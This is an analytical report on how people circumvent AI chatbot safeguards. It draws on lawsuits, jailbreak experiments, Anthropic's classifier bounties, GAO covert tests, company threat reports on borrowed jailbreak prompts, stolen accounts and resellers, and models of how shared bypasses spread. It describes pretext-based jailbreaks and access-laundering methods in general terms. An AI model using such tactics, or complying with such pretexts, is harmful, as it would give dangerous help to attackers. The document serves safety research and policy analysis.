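OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The company also accused him of breaking its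 rules. Gizmodo reported that these rules required parental permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing". He objected, in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

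Both sides describe a safeguard that produced warnings and crisis resources, and a user who got past it with ordinary words. They disagree about who was responsible for the bypass. On either account, it would count as jailbreaking under Grosse and Ebert's definition, with "to obtain desired information" as the motive.

Whether or not OpenAI's argument about its rules succeeds in court, a rule against bypassing safeguards is a poor way to protect someone in crisis. It works by making people afraid of losing their account or getting into trouble, and someone thinking of ending their life has little reason to fear either. The alleged flags matter more for design. If the lawyers' figures are right, monitoring detected the danger that the trained refusal missed, but no response followed.

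On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and put all 12 on hold until a trial judge took over the group (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). No jury had heard either account by then. Two of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned minors, Adam and a 17-year-old (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

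In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports new complaints from eight state attorneys general in the same week. These cases don't show how many young people get past refusals, because families sue after the worst outcomes and a user who received a harmful answer may never have been refused.

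Researchers can test what a chatbot would tell a vulnerable user without involving one. Fortune (2025) described a study of chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts that included no back-and-forth conversations, although these are common among younger people who treat chatbots as companions. Such a test would not detect a safeguard that works for one message but fails over several months of conversation. Fortune also mentioned researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who had posed as 13-year-olds. This method can show how a chatbot responds to children, but not how many children ask it such things, or how many persist after a refusal.

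### Success and malice

Grosse and Ebert asked people whether they had tried to get past a refusal, not whether they had succeeded, so the 231 could include both people who gave up after one rewording and people who nearly always got their answer. Asking about success would help only a little, since many users couldn't judge whether the answer they got was right.

Surveys are even less suited to counting malicious users. The questionnaire was anonymous, which makes honesty easier, but a criminal still has no reason to confess to a research panel. Even if all 231 had answered honestly and none had meant harm, the true share of malicious users among people who try could still be as high as 1.3%, because at that rate a random sample of 231 would include no malicious users about one time in 20. In a country of 50 million adults where 9% had tried to get past a refusal, that share would amount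 to about 58,000 people.

The real number could be far smaller, and most of those people might want nothing worse than help with a petty fraud. But a safeguard against biological weapons has to stop perhaps a handful of people worldwide, and a survey would need an enormous sample to include even one of them. Evidence about that group has to come from the cases that companies and investigators catch, so it leaves out everyone they miss.

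## How unevenly is the skill of circumvention spread?

Beginners can often get an ordinary chatbot to answer a request it has refused. But hundreds of people have spent thousands of hours trying to get past some of the strongest safeguards, with money on offer, and nearly all of them failed. Surveys can't explain the difference because they record who tries, not who succeeds, so experiments and paid contests give better evidence.

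### Beginners and ordinary refusals

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Half were novices and half were experts, based on how they rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

Of the 46 novices, 39 started by simply asking for the story, as did 11 of the 46 experts. None of these requests worked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes to their requests, which also failed. But many novices later got detailed answers, and some came up with a type of pretext that the researchers had not found among 448 jailbreaks collected from the internet. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

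Yu and colleagues conclude that people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs", but their results also show that expertise helped. The researchers scored each answer by how much harmful detail it contained. Experts were more likely to get high scores and tended to succeed more often, while some novices never succeeded. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help design their attempts, which made no statistically significant difference.

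The failed attempts were close to working. When the researchers gave 766 of them to an automated system, it turned 729 into successes. GPT-3.5 is a weak model by today's standards, and a fake news story is a fairly mild request, so the experiment mostly shows that beginners could get past a weak safeguard. It may understate their ability, because participants received a $15 gift card whether or not they succeeded, and some may have stopped out of boredom.

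Newer models have not stopped determined testers either. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that two of the chatbots gave information on building a bomb designed to cause mass casualties, and the other two on attacking the electrical grid. Safeguards responded in every test by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got past all of them with common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours.

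According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most widely used platforms and assigned each to a scenario at random, which prevented the testers from picking the easier scenario for a given platform. Each platform faced only one scenario, so the tests can't show which company's safeguards are weakest.

Four successes in four tests would happen about one time in 20 even if the true success rate were only 47%. More importantly, the tests provide little evidence about beginners. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable, which an amateur working alone could hardly do. It also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

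### Simple words and missing complaints

If circumvention took unusual skill, the conversations in which people attempt it might be more elaborate than others. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) looked for such a difference in a sample of 103,981 conversations from a collection of 2,224,629. The collection covered both the general public and more specialised groups, such as people attacking models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They measured features such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was.

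They found almost no difference. Their measure, Cliff's delta, is the chance that a random conversation from one group scores higher than a random one from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it averaged 0.016. Ignoring ties, that means the first conversation scores higher 50.8% of the time. Positive and negative values can cancel in an average, but only three of the 36 comparisons went beyond 0.15 in either direction. The largest difference was in length, where a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

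Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations with software that scores text for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the user's messages and the chatbot's replies both scored above 0.5, as a failed jailbreak if only the user's messages did, and as normal otherwise. They defined jailbreaks by outcome because intent is hard to measure. But this method may count someone who swears at a chatbot over a chess game as a failed jailbreaker, and someone who obtains instructions for a poison by politely claiming to be a pharmacist as an ordinary user. The study therefore compares toxic conversations with non-toxic ones, and the most skilful deceivers are probably in the non-toxic group.

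Complexity is also a poor measure of skill, because a short pretext can take more expertise than a long, convoluted one. Evidence from Creo and colleagues supports the claim that people who send a chatbot toxic messages mostly do so in ordinary language. It gives weaker support to their broader inference that there is a practical ceiling on how sophisticated human jailbreaks become.

Creo and colleagues also found that replies in one of the collections became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, although users' messages hardly changed. They attribute this to updates to the models. If they are right, users got fewer toxic answers because the safeguards improved, not because the users became less skilled or less interested.

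*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people with little biological training difficult tasks relevant to biological weapons. Some could use several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

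Participants wrote notes after each task, and a language model labelled the notes. It found complaints about safeguards in 10.4% of cases, and the remaining 89.6% are people who did not mention difficulty. The suggested questions covered where people had got stuck and when the AI had been frustrating, but none of them mentioned safeguards. The 89.6% would therefore include participants who never met a refusal and participants who met several but wrote about something else, neither of whom showed any skill at circumvention, along with those who did show it by persuading a model to comply within seconds.

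It is also unclear what base the percentage uses. The paper gives it as 57 participants, but no whole number of people out of 57 comes to 10.4%. Many of the 57 also never had access to AI, because most participants worked under only one of the two conditions. The published shares for the AI group fit a base of 77, which would make 10.4% eight complaints, so the researchers may have counted the same person more than once. The labels also look doubtful. "LLM refusal" was applied to 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the group without AI, so either the label means something other than a model refusing or the labelling was poor.

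When Zhang and colleagues gave the longest virology task to four models without a human user, two of them refused most or all of it. Participants who met a refusal could ask another model. The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience in prompt engineering (wording requests to get better results from a model), and the paper mentions expert red teamers among them.

The same paper reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to just over 17%.

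That is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. When they said they were 100% confident, their average score was only about 45%, so even if the safeguards gave them no trouble, many of them could not have told a good answer from a bad one.

### Bounties on hardened systems

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to attack a prototype of its classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants were asked to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single approach that worked on all ten.

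Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the same work, reports 183 active participants over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That averages about 26 hours each.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as an approach that produced at least half as much detail on every question as the same model would give without safeguards. When the researchers required detail similar to that of the unprotected model, nobody got more than six of the ten answers. Some harmful information still got out, and it might have been enough for someone who needed only one answer.

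One report initially seemed to meet the standard, but Sharma and colleagues found that it had been helped by a fault in how they had installed the system, so they did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but such a fault would have been just as useful to a real attacker. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions, which would have made it impractical as a product.

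In February 2025 Anthropic opened an eight-level challenge to the public. The Decoder reported that the first person to pass all eight levels did so within six days, by which time participants had together sent about 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. According to an unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, four of the 339 participants (1.2%) eventually passed every level, and one of them (0.3%) had a true universal jailbreak. These percentages include people who gave up after ten minutes as well as people who worked all week, so they probably understate what persistent people could do.

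*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of four successive designs, this time with eight questions. A bypass counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and as universal if it drew answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Of these, universal | Time taken by those who succeeded |
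|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal only) |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal only) |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version, using the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking it. It had the lowest rate of high-risk bypasses, with one success in 198,000 attempts. This is weak evidence that it was harder to bypass than the first design. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce between three and four successes on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers had also changed the questions and the payments by the time they tested the third design,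 which makes the results harder to compare.

People who bypass a safeguard may get worse answers from the model as a result. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of a kind that had worked against the first design and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The loss depended heavily on the attack, so part of an attacker's skill may lie in finding a bypass that preserves the model's ability to answer hard questions.

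### Skill, luck and hours

The person who broke the final version took 30 hours, while all the participants together spent 1,736. That person may have been lucky rather than far more skilled than the rest. If everyone were equally skilled and each hour of work had a 1 in 1,736 chance of success, 58 people working 30 hours each would produce one success on average.

Repeated success by the same people would be better evidence of unequal skill, as would experts succeeding where other motivated people had failed. There is some evidence of the second kind. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. Government testers also made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, while participants in its bounty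 found none.

These comparisons don't isolate skill. The experts had automated tools, and professional testers may have more time, better information about the system and colleagues to consult. Whether an attacker's advantage comes from talent or from a well-equipped team may not matter to a company defending a model, but it matters for predicting who else could acquire that advantage, since people can buy or share tools more easily than talent.

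The longest record of expert performance comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests. Its main result on safeguards, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), is that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

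A 40-fold increase is impressive progress, but several hours is still less than a working day, so the better-defended models slowed professionals down without keeping them out. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledges that every system the Institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies.

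It is harder to say how the same improvement affects amateurs. If they took ten times as long as the professionals, a bypass that once took them under two hours would now take nearly 70, and many would give up. But nobody has measured that ratio, and we can't calculate it from the bounties because their participants attacked different systems and many were not amateurs.

Measuring effort in hours also leaves out the number of attempts. Participants attacking Anthropic's final version made about 114 attempts an hour. A customer who did this with an ordinary account would risk alerting the company's monitors. For a beginner who relies on trying many things, losing the account could be a bigger obstacle than the classifier.

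### A model of skill and difficulty

A simple model can reconcile the beginners who fooled GPT-3.5 with the bounty hunters who got nowhere. It borrows a formula that psychologists use to score tests, in which the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. For a single attempt to get past a safeguard, the formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty)).

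When skill equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The units have no meaning of their own, but each extra point of skill multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7. Suppose a beginner has a skill of −1 and an expert a skill of 2. These numbers and the difficulties in the table below are invented.

| Difficulty of the safeguard | Beginner succeeds | Expert succeeds | Gap in percentage points | Expert's chance as a multiple of the beginner's |
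|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 88% | 99% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 82% | 64 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 27% | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.012% | 0.25% | 0.2 | 20 |

The two people are the same in every row, and the expert's odds of success are always about 20 times the beginner's. Against the weakest safeguard, the expert has little room to do better because the beginner nearly always succeeds. At a difficulty of 3, most of the expert's attempts also fail, but the expert is 15 times as likely as the beginner to succeed. Whether the skill of circumvention looks common or rare therefore depends on which safeguard researchers use to test it.

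GPT-3.5 in 2023 belongs near the top of the table, though probably not in the first row, because some novices failed completely. Anthropic's classifiers belong near the bottom. The improvement in chatbots' replies in June 2023 would move them down the table, since the same users faced a harder safeguard.

The model also shows why one company can do well in a bounty and badly in a covert test. GAO tested Claude among other platforms, but it asked about a conventional bomb and the electrical grid, whereas the bounties covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI system may have a difficulty of 8 on one topic and 0 on another. GAO also needed only one viable plan from each platform, while a universal jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to every question on the list.

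Repeated attempts narrow the gap between beginners and experts. At a difficulty of 3, the expert needs three tries to have at least an even chance of succeeding once, and the beginner needs 39. Either could make that many tries in an evening. If the company suspends the account after five tries, the expert's chance of success is 79% and the beginner's is 9%, so a limit on attempts does most to stop the people who depend on persistence. These figures assume that each try is independent of the last, but people may learn from their failures or repeat an idea that was never going to work.

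Beginners can account for most of the successes against even a hard safeguard if they far outnumber experts. In a hypothetical group of 99 beginners and one expert, each trying once, about 88 of the 100 succeed at a difficulty of −3, and the expert accounts for roughly 1% of the successes. At a difficulty of 3, only about two succeed, and the expert's share rises to 13%. Making the safeguard harder still would never raise that share above 17%, because the expert's odds of success are 20 times a beginner's but there are 99 beginners. For experts to account for most of the successes, they would have to be less rare or more skilled relative to beginners.

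The model's weakest assumption is that skill is a single number. A virologist who can't program can make a dangerous request sound like routine work, while a programmer who knows no virology can automate thousands of attempts. A classifier that became better at spotting false pretexts would then be harder for the virologist to get past, but hardly any harder for the programmer. To measure this, researchers would have to test the same people on several kinds of safeguard. Yu and colleagues used only one kind, and each bounty had its own volunteers.

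The model also assumes that people rely only on their own skill. But a beginner who pastes in a bypass that an expert devised has close to the expert's chance of success on that attempt.

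## Do malicious users invent their own ways round or borrow them?

The malicious users whom AI companies catch seem to borrow far more than they invent. They copy published prompts, run software that strangers wrote, and log in through accounts that someone else stole or faked. The evidence comes mostly from threat reports, in which a company describes people it found misusing its models. The companies choose which cases to describe and don't publish totals, so readers can't tell from these reports what share of attackers borrow.

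Attackers also borrow things that have nothing to do with safeguards. A criminal who downloads a program for scanning networks saves some work but still has to get the AI to help.

### Google's reports, January 2025 to November 2026

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes state-backed hackers' attempts to jailbreak its chatbot, Gemini, as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that the hackers came from more than 20 countries and had failed to find any novel techniques. They used Gemini for research, coding and writing. According to Fortune (2025), they tried to get round its safeguards less often, and in one such case a group entered several published jailbreak prompts in the hope of getting attack code.

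The hackers may still have been skilled. Copying a published jailbreak takes a minute, so even an expert would sensibly try that first. Someone who only wants help understanding a public document doesn't need a jailbreak.

A year later, some groups were writing their own pretexts. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a China-based group that posed as a security researcher trying out a testing tool. Another China-based group used Gemini several days a week, but the model did not comply when the group tried to create things that Google's policies forbid. Attackers can't always reuse a pretext unchanged, because it has to suit the request. But pretending to be a professional takes little invention, and the tracker's May 2026 edition calls it a simple technique.

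By May, attackers were using more elaborate methods to get access to AI models. One China-linked group had tried to automate the registration of premium accounts, and another had pooled accounts from several AI companies. A group with a steady supply of accounts loses little when a company bans one. Both groups relied on software that anyone could download, so even state-linked attackers were borrowing their tools. Google had still not seen anyone make a breakthrough against the core security of the leading models.

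The main example in the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is an attack in which criminals broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal login details from many other victims, all in under six hours. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for AI agents, which then did most of the work with little human input. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), playbooks prepared in advance directed the scanning and theft. Such a playbook is a text file, so attackers can share it as easily as a jailbreak prompt, and it covers a whole operation rather than a single answer.

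The market for access also changed. Mitchell reports that demand for stolen accounts at AI companies had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled during 2026. Techzine describes an earlier campaign in which thieves resold access at 40 to 60% below the retail price, so buyers could save money as well as hide their identity. The price rise would be a sign that safeguards were working if bans had made working accounts scarce, but prices could also have risen because more criminals wanted accounts or because the models had become more useful.

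The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a continuing move from basic prompting to teams of AI agents. Over the whole period, the wording that attackers used on Gemini changed from published jailbreaks to fairly ordinary lies, and supplying accounts became a business. Some of this may reflect changes in what Google looked for, since the first report concentrated on what people typed into Gemini and the later ones draw more on break-ins that Google's investigators examined elsewhere.

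### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In November 2025, the company had described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely by itself. It now reports that this method has appeared among every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download published attack frameworks that provide much of the same tooling.

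One of these attackers was a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker who worked alone and targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacker ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid AI service, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. This person both invented and borrowed methods. The hacker wrote the software that found the keys and, with Claude's help, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in a website system, but also used other people's keys and a published attack framework.

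Anthropic also found two undergraduates among the operators of an espionage group that had targeted about fifty organisations. The company concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer indicates who is behind it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) attributes a similar view to Google.

OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, sounded less alarmed. It found that attackers were mostly adding OpenAI's models to methods they already used, which made them faster but did not give them new kinds of attack. The two companies' findings are compatible, because Anthropic also describes the attacks it saw as familiar and says they now take a different amount of labour. For example, a lone hacker's campaign against 42 targets, using well-known methods, might once have needed a team.

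The clearest case of systematic invention in Anthropic's report comes from an AI company that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning. The company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make the model reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign.

If a developer plans to send a million requests, running 12,000 experiments to find a bypass adds only 1.2% to the total. Someone who wants a single answer would have to send the same 12,000 extra requests to get it, so copying or buying a bypass makes far more sense. We should therefore expect invention mainly from people who will use a bypass many times or can sell it.

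Attackers also reuse their own discoveries. A Russian-speaking criminal found a way to steal API keys from one AI company's supplier, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal said the goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen different approaches failed. A method that works on many targets therefore did not help much against a better-defended one.

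Some malicious users hardly need a jailbreak. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. But the studio relied on resellers to get round Anthropic's ban on use from China.

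### Prompts, packages and paid services

Publishing a bypass is the easiest way to pass it on. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 131 communities of related prompts and found 28 accounts whose users had kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. As far as anyone knows, these users were hobbyists, and many of the hackers and artists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had shared their results in the same spirit. But anyone can use a published prompt, including the state-backed group that tried several on Gemini.

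Someone who copies a prompt still has to find one that works and replace it when the AI company fixes the weakness. Software can remove this work. Google examined Android malware containing a ready-made prompt that assigns Gemini a harmless role, then asks it to help operate the victim's phone. A criminal who uses this malware doesn't have to write a prompt or know that a safeguard exists.

A paid service can also manage accounts for its users. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer took about an hour to draft a grant application with Claude for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. Another platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its developer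 treated refusals as a customer service problem and returned within days of a ban.

Anthropic does not claim that these researchers intended harm, but their cases help explain how skill spreads. The customers were experts in biology who didn't need to learn how to hide their location, because the platform's developer handled that for them. A skilled programmer would find it harder to buy biological expertise through a reseller, since a relay provides access to a model but can't check the model's answers.

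Buyers can't easily check what they are getting either. Google found that one underground service, advertised as an independent AI model, actually ran on jailbroken commercial models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* adds that Gemini was among them, and that criminals steal API keys to sustain such services. Anthropic describes a worse case, in which a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

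Fraud of this sort should put some buyers off, and others may get less capability than they paid for. A product advertised as an "unrestricted" model may be an old model, a stolen account or nothing at all, so the advertisement is poor evidence that anyone has got past a leading company's safeguards.

### Storm-2139 and the division of labour

In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia over the abuse of its AI services by a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group as a network of creators, providers and end users. The case shows how people with different skills can work together to circumvent safeguards.

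The creators developed the tools that made the abuse possible. According to Security Affairs, the providers modified these tools and supplied them to end users, who made illicit images, often sexual ones of celebrities. Microsoft says the group altered what the company's AI services could do, resold access to them, and gave customers detailed instructions for producing the forbidden content. SC Media's *Microsoft continues cracks down on global generative AI cybercrime network* reports that the scheme involved compromised accounts on Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. It also reports that Microsoft had identified four foreign and two American developers.

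A creator needed enough technical skill to defeat the safeguards. A provider needed enough to adapt someone else's tool and keep it running, and a way to find customers. An end user needed only to get the tool and follow instructions. As a hypothetical example, if each creator had supplied five providers and each provider had supplied 40 end users, one creator's tool would have reached 200 people who lacked the skill to defeat the safeguards themselves.

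Selling access to a model works particularly well for images, because customers can see at once whether a picture is what they wanted, without any subject knowledge. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology experiment, by contrast, often felt certain of answers that were wrong. Selling access therefore spreads the ability to make fake nudes more reliably than the ability to make a pathogen, even if the same tool unlocks both.

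Dividing the work also creates weak points. Microsoft seized infrastructure the group depended on, and Security Affairs reports that members then speculated about one another's identities and traded blame. Some suspects emailed to say that others were responsible. When the supply stopped, an end user who had never learned to get past the safeguards would have had no way to do so unless another provider was available. Much of this account comes from Microsoft, which was the plaintiff, and the quarrels are not evidence of how many customers gave up.

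### How the harm from a shared bypass grows

A bypass does more harm when more people use it and when it works for longer. As a first approximation,

total harm = users × uses per user per day × days before the fix × harm per use.

Suppose 2,000 people each use a shared bypass once a day until the company fixes it. They use it 60,000 times if the fix takes 30 days and 4,000 times if it takes two, a 93% reduction.

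This assumes that all 2,000 people have the bypass from the first day and keep wanting to use it. The value of a quick fix changes a great deal under other assumptions:

| How people use the bypass | Uses if fixed after 30 days | Uses if fixed after 2 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 start at once and use it daily | 60,000 | 4,000 | 15 |
| Users join at a steady rate, reach 2,000 on day 30, and use it daily | 30,000 | about 133 | 225 |
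| All 2,000 use it once, on the first day | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

In the second row, a quick fix both shortens the time each person has and stops most people from ever joining. In the third, it comes too late to help. The third row may best describe someone who wants a single dangerous document, since a fix can't take back an answer the model has already given. The first two better describe a criminal who needs the model's help every day.

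Sharing a bypass also helps the company notice it sooner. If each use has a 1 in 4,000 chance of alerting the company, it will notice a bypass used 2,000 times a day after two days on average, and one used 20 times a day after 200 days. The average number of uses before it notices is 4,000 in both cases, so under this assumption sharing makes the harm happen sooner but doesn't increase the total.

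The difference arises after the company notices the weakness. If the repair takes another 28 days, the 2,000 users add 56,000 uses in that time and the 20 users add 560. This brings the totals to 60,000 for the large group and 4,560 for the small one. Slow repair therefore allows the most additional uses when a bypass is popular.

The small group could still do more damage overall, but each use would have to do a little over 13 times as much harm. That is quite possible if its members are professional criminals and the large group is mostly playing. The small group may also be better at avoiding attention. The company's own staff can read a published jailbreak, so they might notice it even sooner than its number of uses would suggest.

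Some shared bypasses have lasted a long time. Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Those were early models, and companies now watch for published jailbreaks more closely. Stolen accounts differ because a seller who loses one can replace it without finding a new weakness in the model.

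### The attackers whom nobody catches

Attackers who make mistakes are easier for a company to notice. Google says it acted against several campaigns because the attackers failed to cover their tracks. One of the data thieves in Anthropic's report exposed the address of his server and left passwords in his software. An attacker who avoided such mistakes would be less likely to appear in either report.

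In biology, Anthropic similarly regards open talk of causing harm as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. More skilled people can pass the work off as ordinary research. The people most likely to invent a good bypass are probably also the most likely to hide it.

The cases companies choose to publish can make malicious users seem more inventive than they are. Anthropic describes its cases as "the most notable and novel" activity it has found, not as typical misuse. When it instead reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

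A hypothetical example shows how far these two biases could distort the apparent share of inventors. Suppose there are 900 borrowers and 100 inventors, and a company catches half of the borrowers but only 5% of the inventors. It catches 450 borrowers and five inventors, so inventors make up about 1% of its cases although they are 10% of the attackers. If the company then publishes all five inventors' cases, because they are interesting, but only one in every 90 of the borrowers' cases, inventors will make up half of the cases in its report.

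Each company also has a limited view of what happens outside its own products. In May 2026, Google reported a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw, the first of its kind that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code and did not think the criminals had used Gemini. That evidence can't show whether they had to bypass any safeguards, let alone whether they devised the bypass themselves.

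Attackers who run their own models are even harder to observe. Techzine reports that one group with links to China runs open-weight models on computers it has broken into, where no AI company can monitor their use. Google learned of this case anyway, but a group that did the same on its own hardware might leave no evidence.

The companies also have commercial interests. Google sells the models it describes as resilient, and Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for giving powerful models only to approved users, which it already does. These interests are a reason to trust what the reports establish about particular attackers more than what they imply about attackers in general. They don't make the individual cases false, and several of the cases reflect badly on the companies' own safeguards.

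The evidence for borrowing is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on a count. State-linked groups, thieves and a lone political hacker all used published tools, and the resellers could not have stayed in business without customers. The evidence that invention is rare is much weaker. A company could test whether invention is rare by secretly planting weaknesses in a model and recording how many users found each one independently before anyone published it. The weaknesses would have to be harmless, and the company would have to detect their use reliably, even by people trying to hide it.

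## When a route is blocked, how many people take another?

After Microsoft seized infrastructure that Storm-2139 relied on, some of the group's customers may have found another supplier, and others may have given up. Finding another supplier would be displacement, in which a person who can't use one route reaches the same end by another route, target or tool. Researchers have measured displacement among burglars, hijackers, readers of censored news and visitors to adult websites. Their results give a scale for judging displacement among AI users.

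### A measure of what a block achieves

Suppose a safeguard blocks *N* people, each of whom would have done an amount of harm *h*, making *N* × *h* in all. A share *s* of them take another route, and each of these then does *r* times the original harm. The harm that remains is *sN* × *rh*, which is *s* × *r* of the original total. So

net reduction = 1 − *s* × *r*.

If 40% of the blocked people take another route and each does 70% as much harm as before, *s* × *r* is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the safeguard prevents 72% of the harm. It would displace nearly all the harm only if *s* × *r* were close to 1.

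The safeguard increases total harm when *s* × *r* is above 1. Since *s* can't be more than 1, this happens only if people do more harm by the new route than by the old one. If half of them take the new route and each does three times as much harm, the total rises by 50%. The value of *r* is below 1 when the second-best route is slower or works less well, and above 1 when the new route leads to something worse or takes people out of sight of someone who might have stopped them.

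### Burglars and hijackers

Criminologists have long faced the objection that preventing a crime in one place only moves it to another, an effect called displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they began with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 had looked for displacement or its opposite, making 574 separate checks in total.

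The reviewers found evidence of displacement in 26% of the inspections. In 27% they found the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places or categories that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 studies that allowed the two amounts to be compared, less crime tended to be displaced than prevented.

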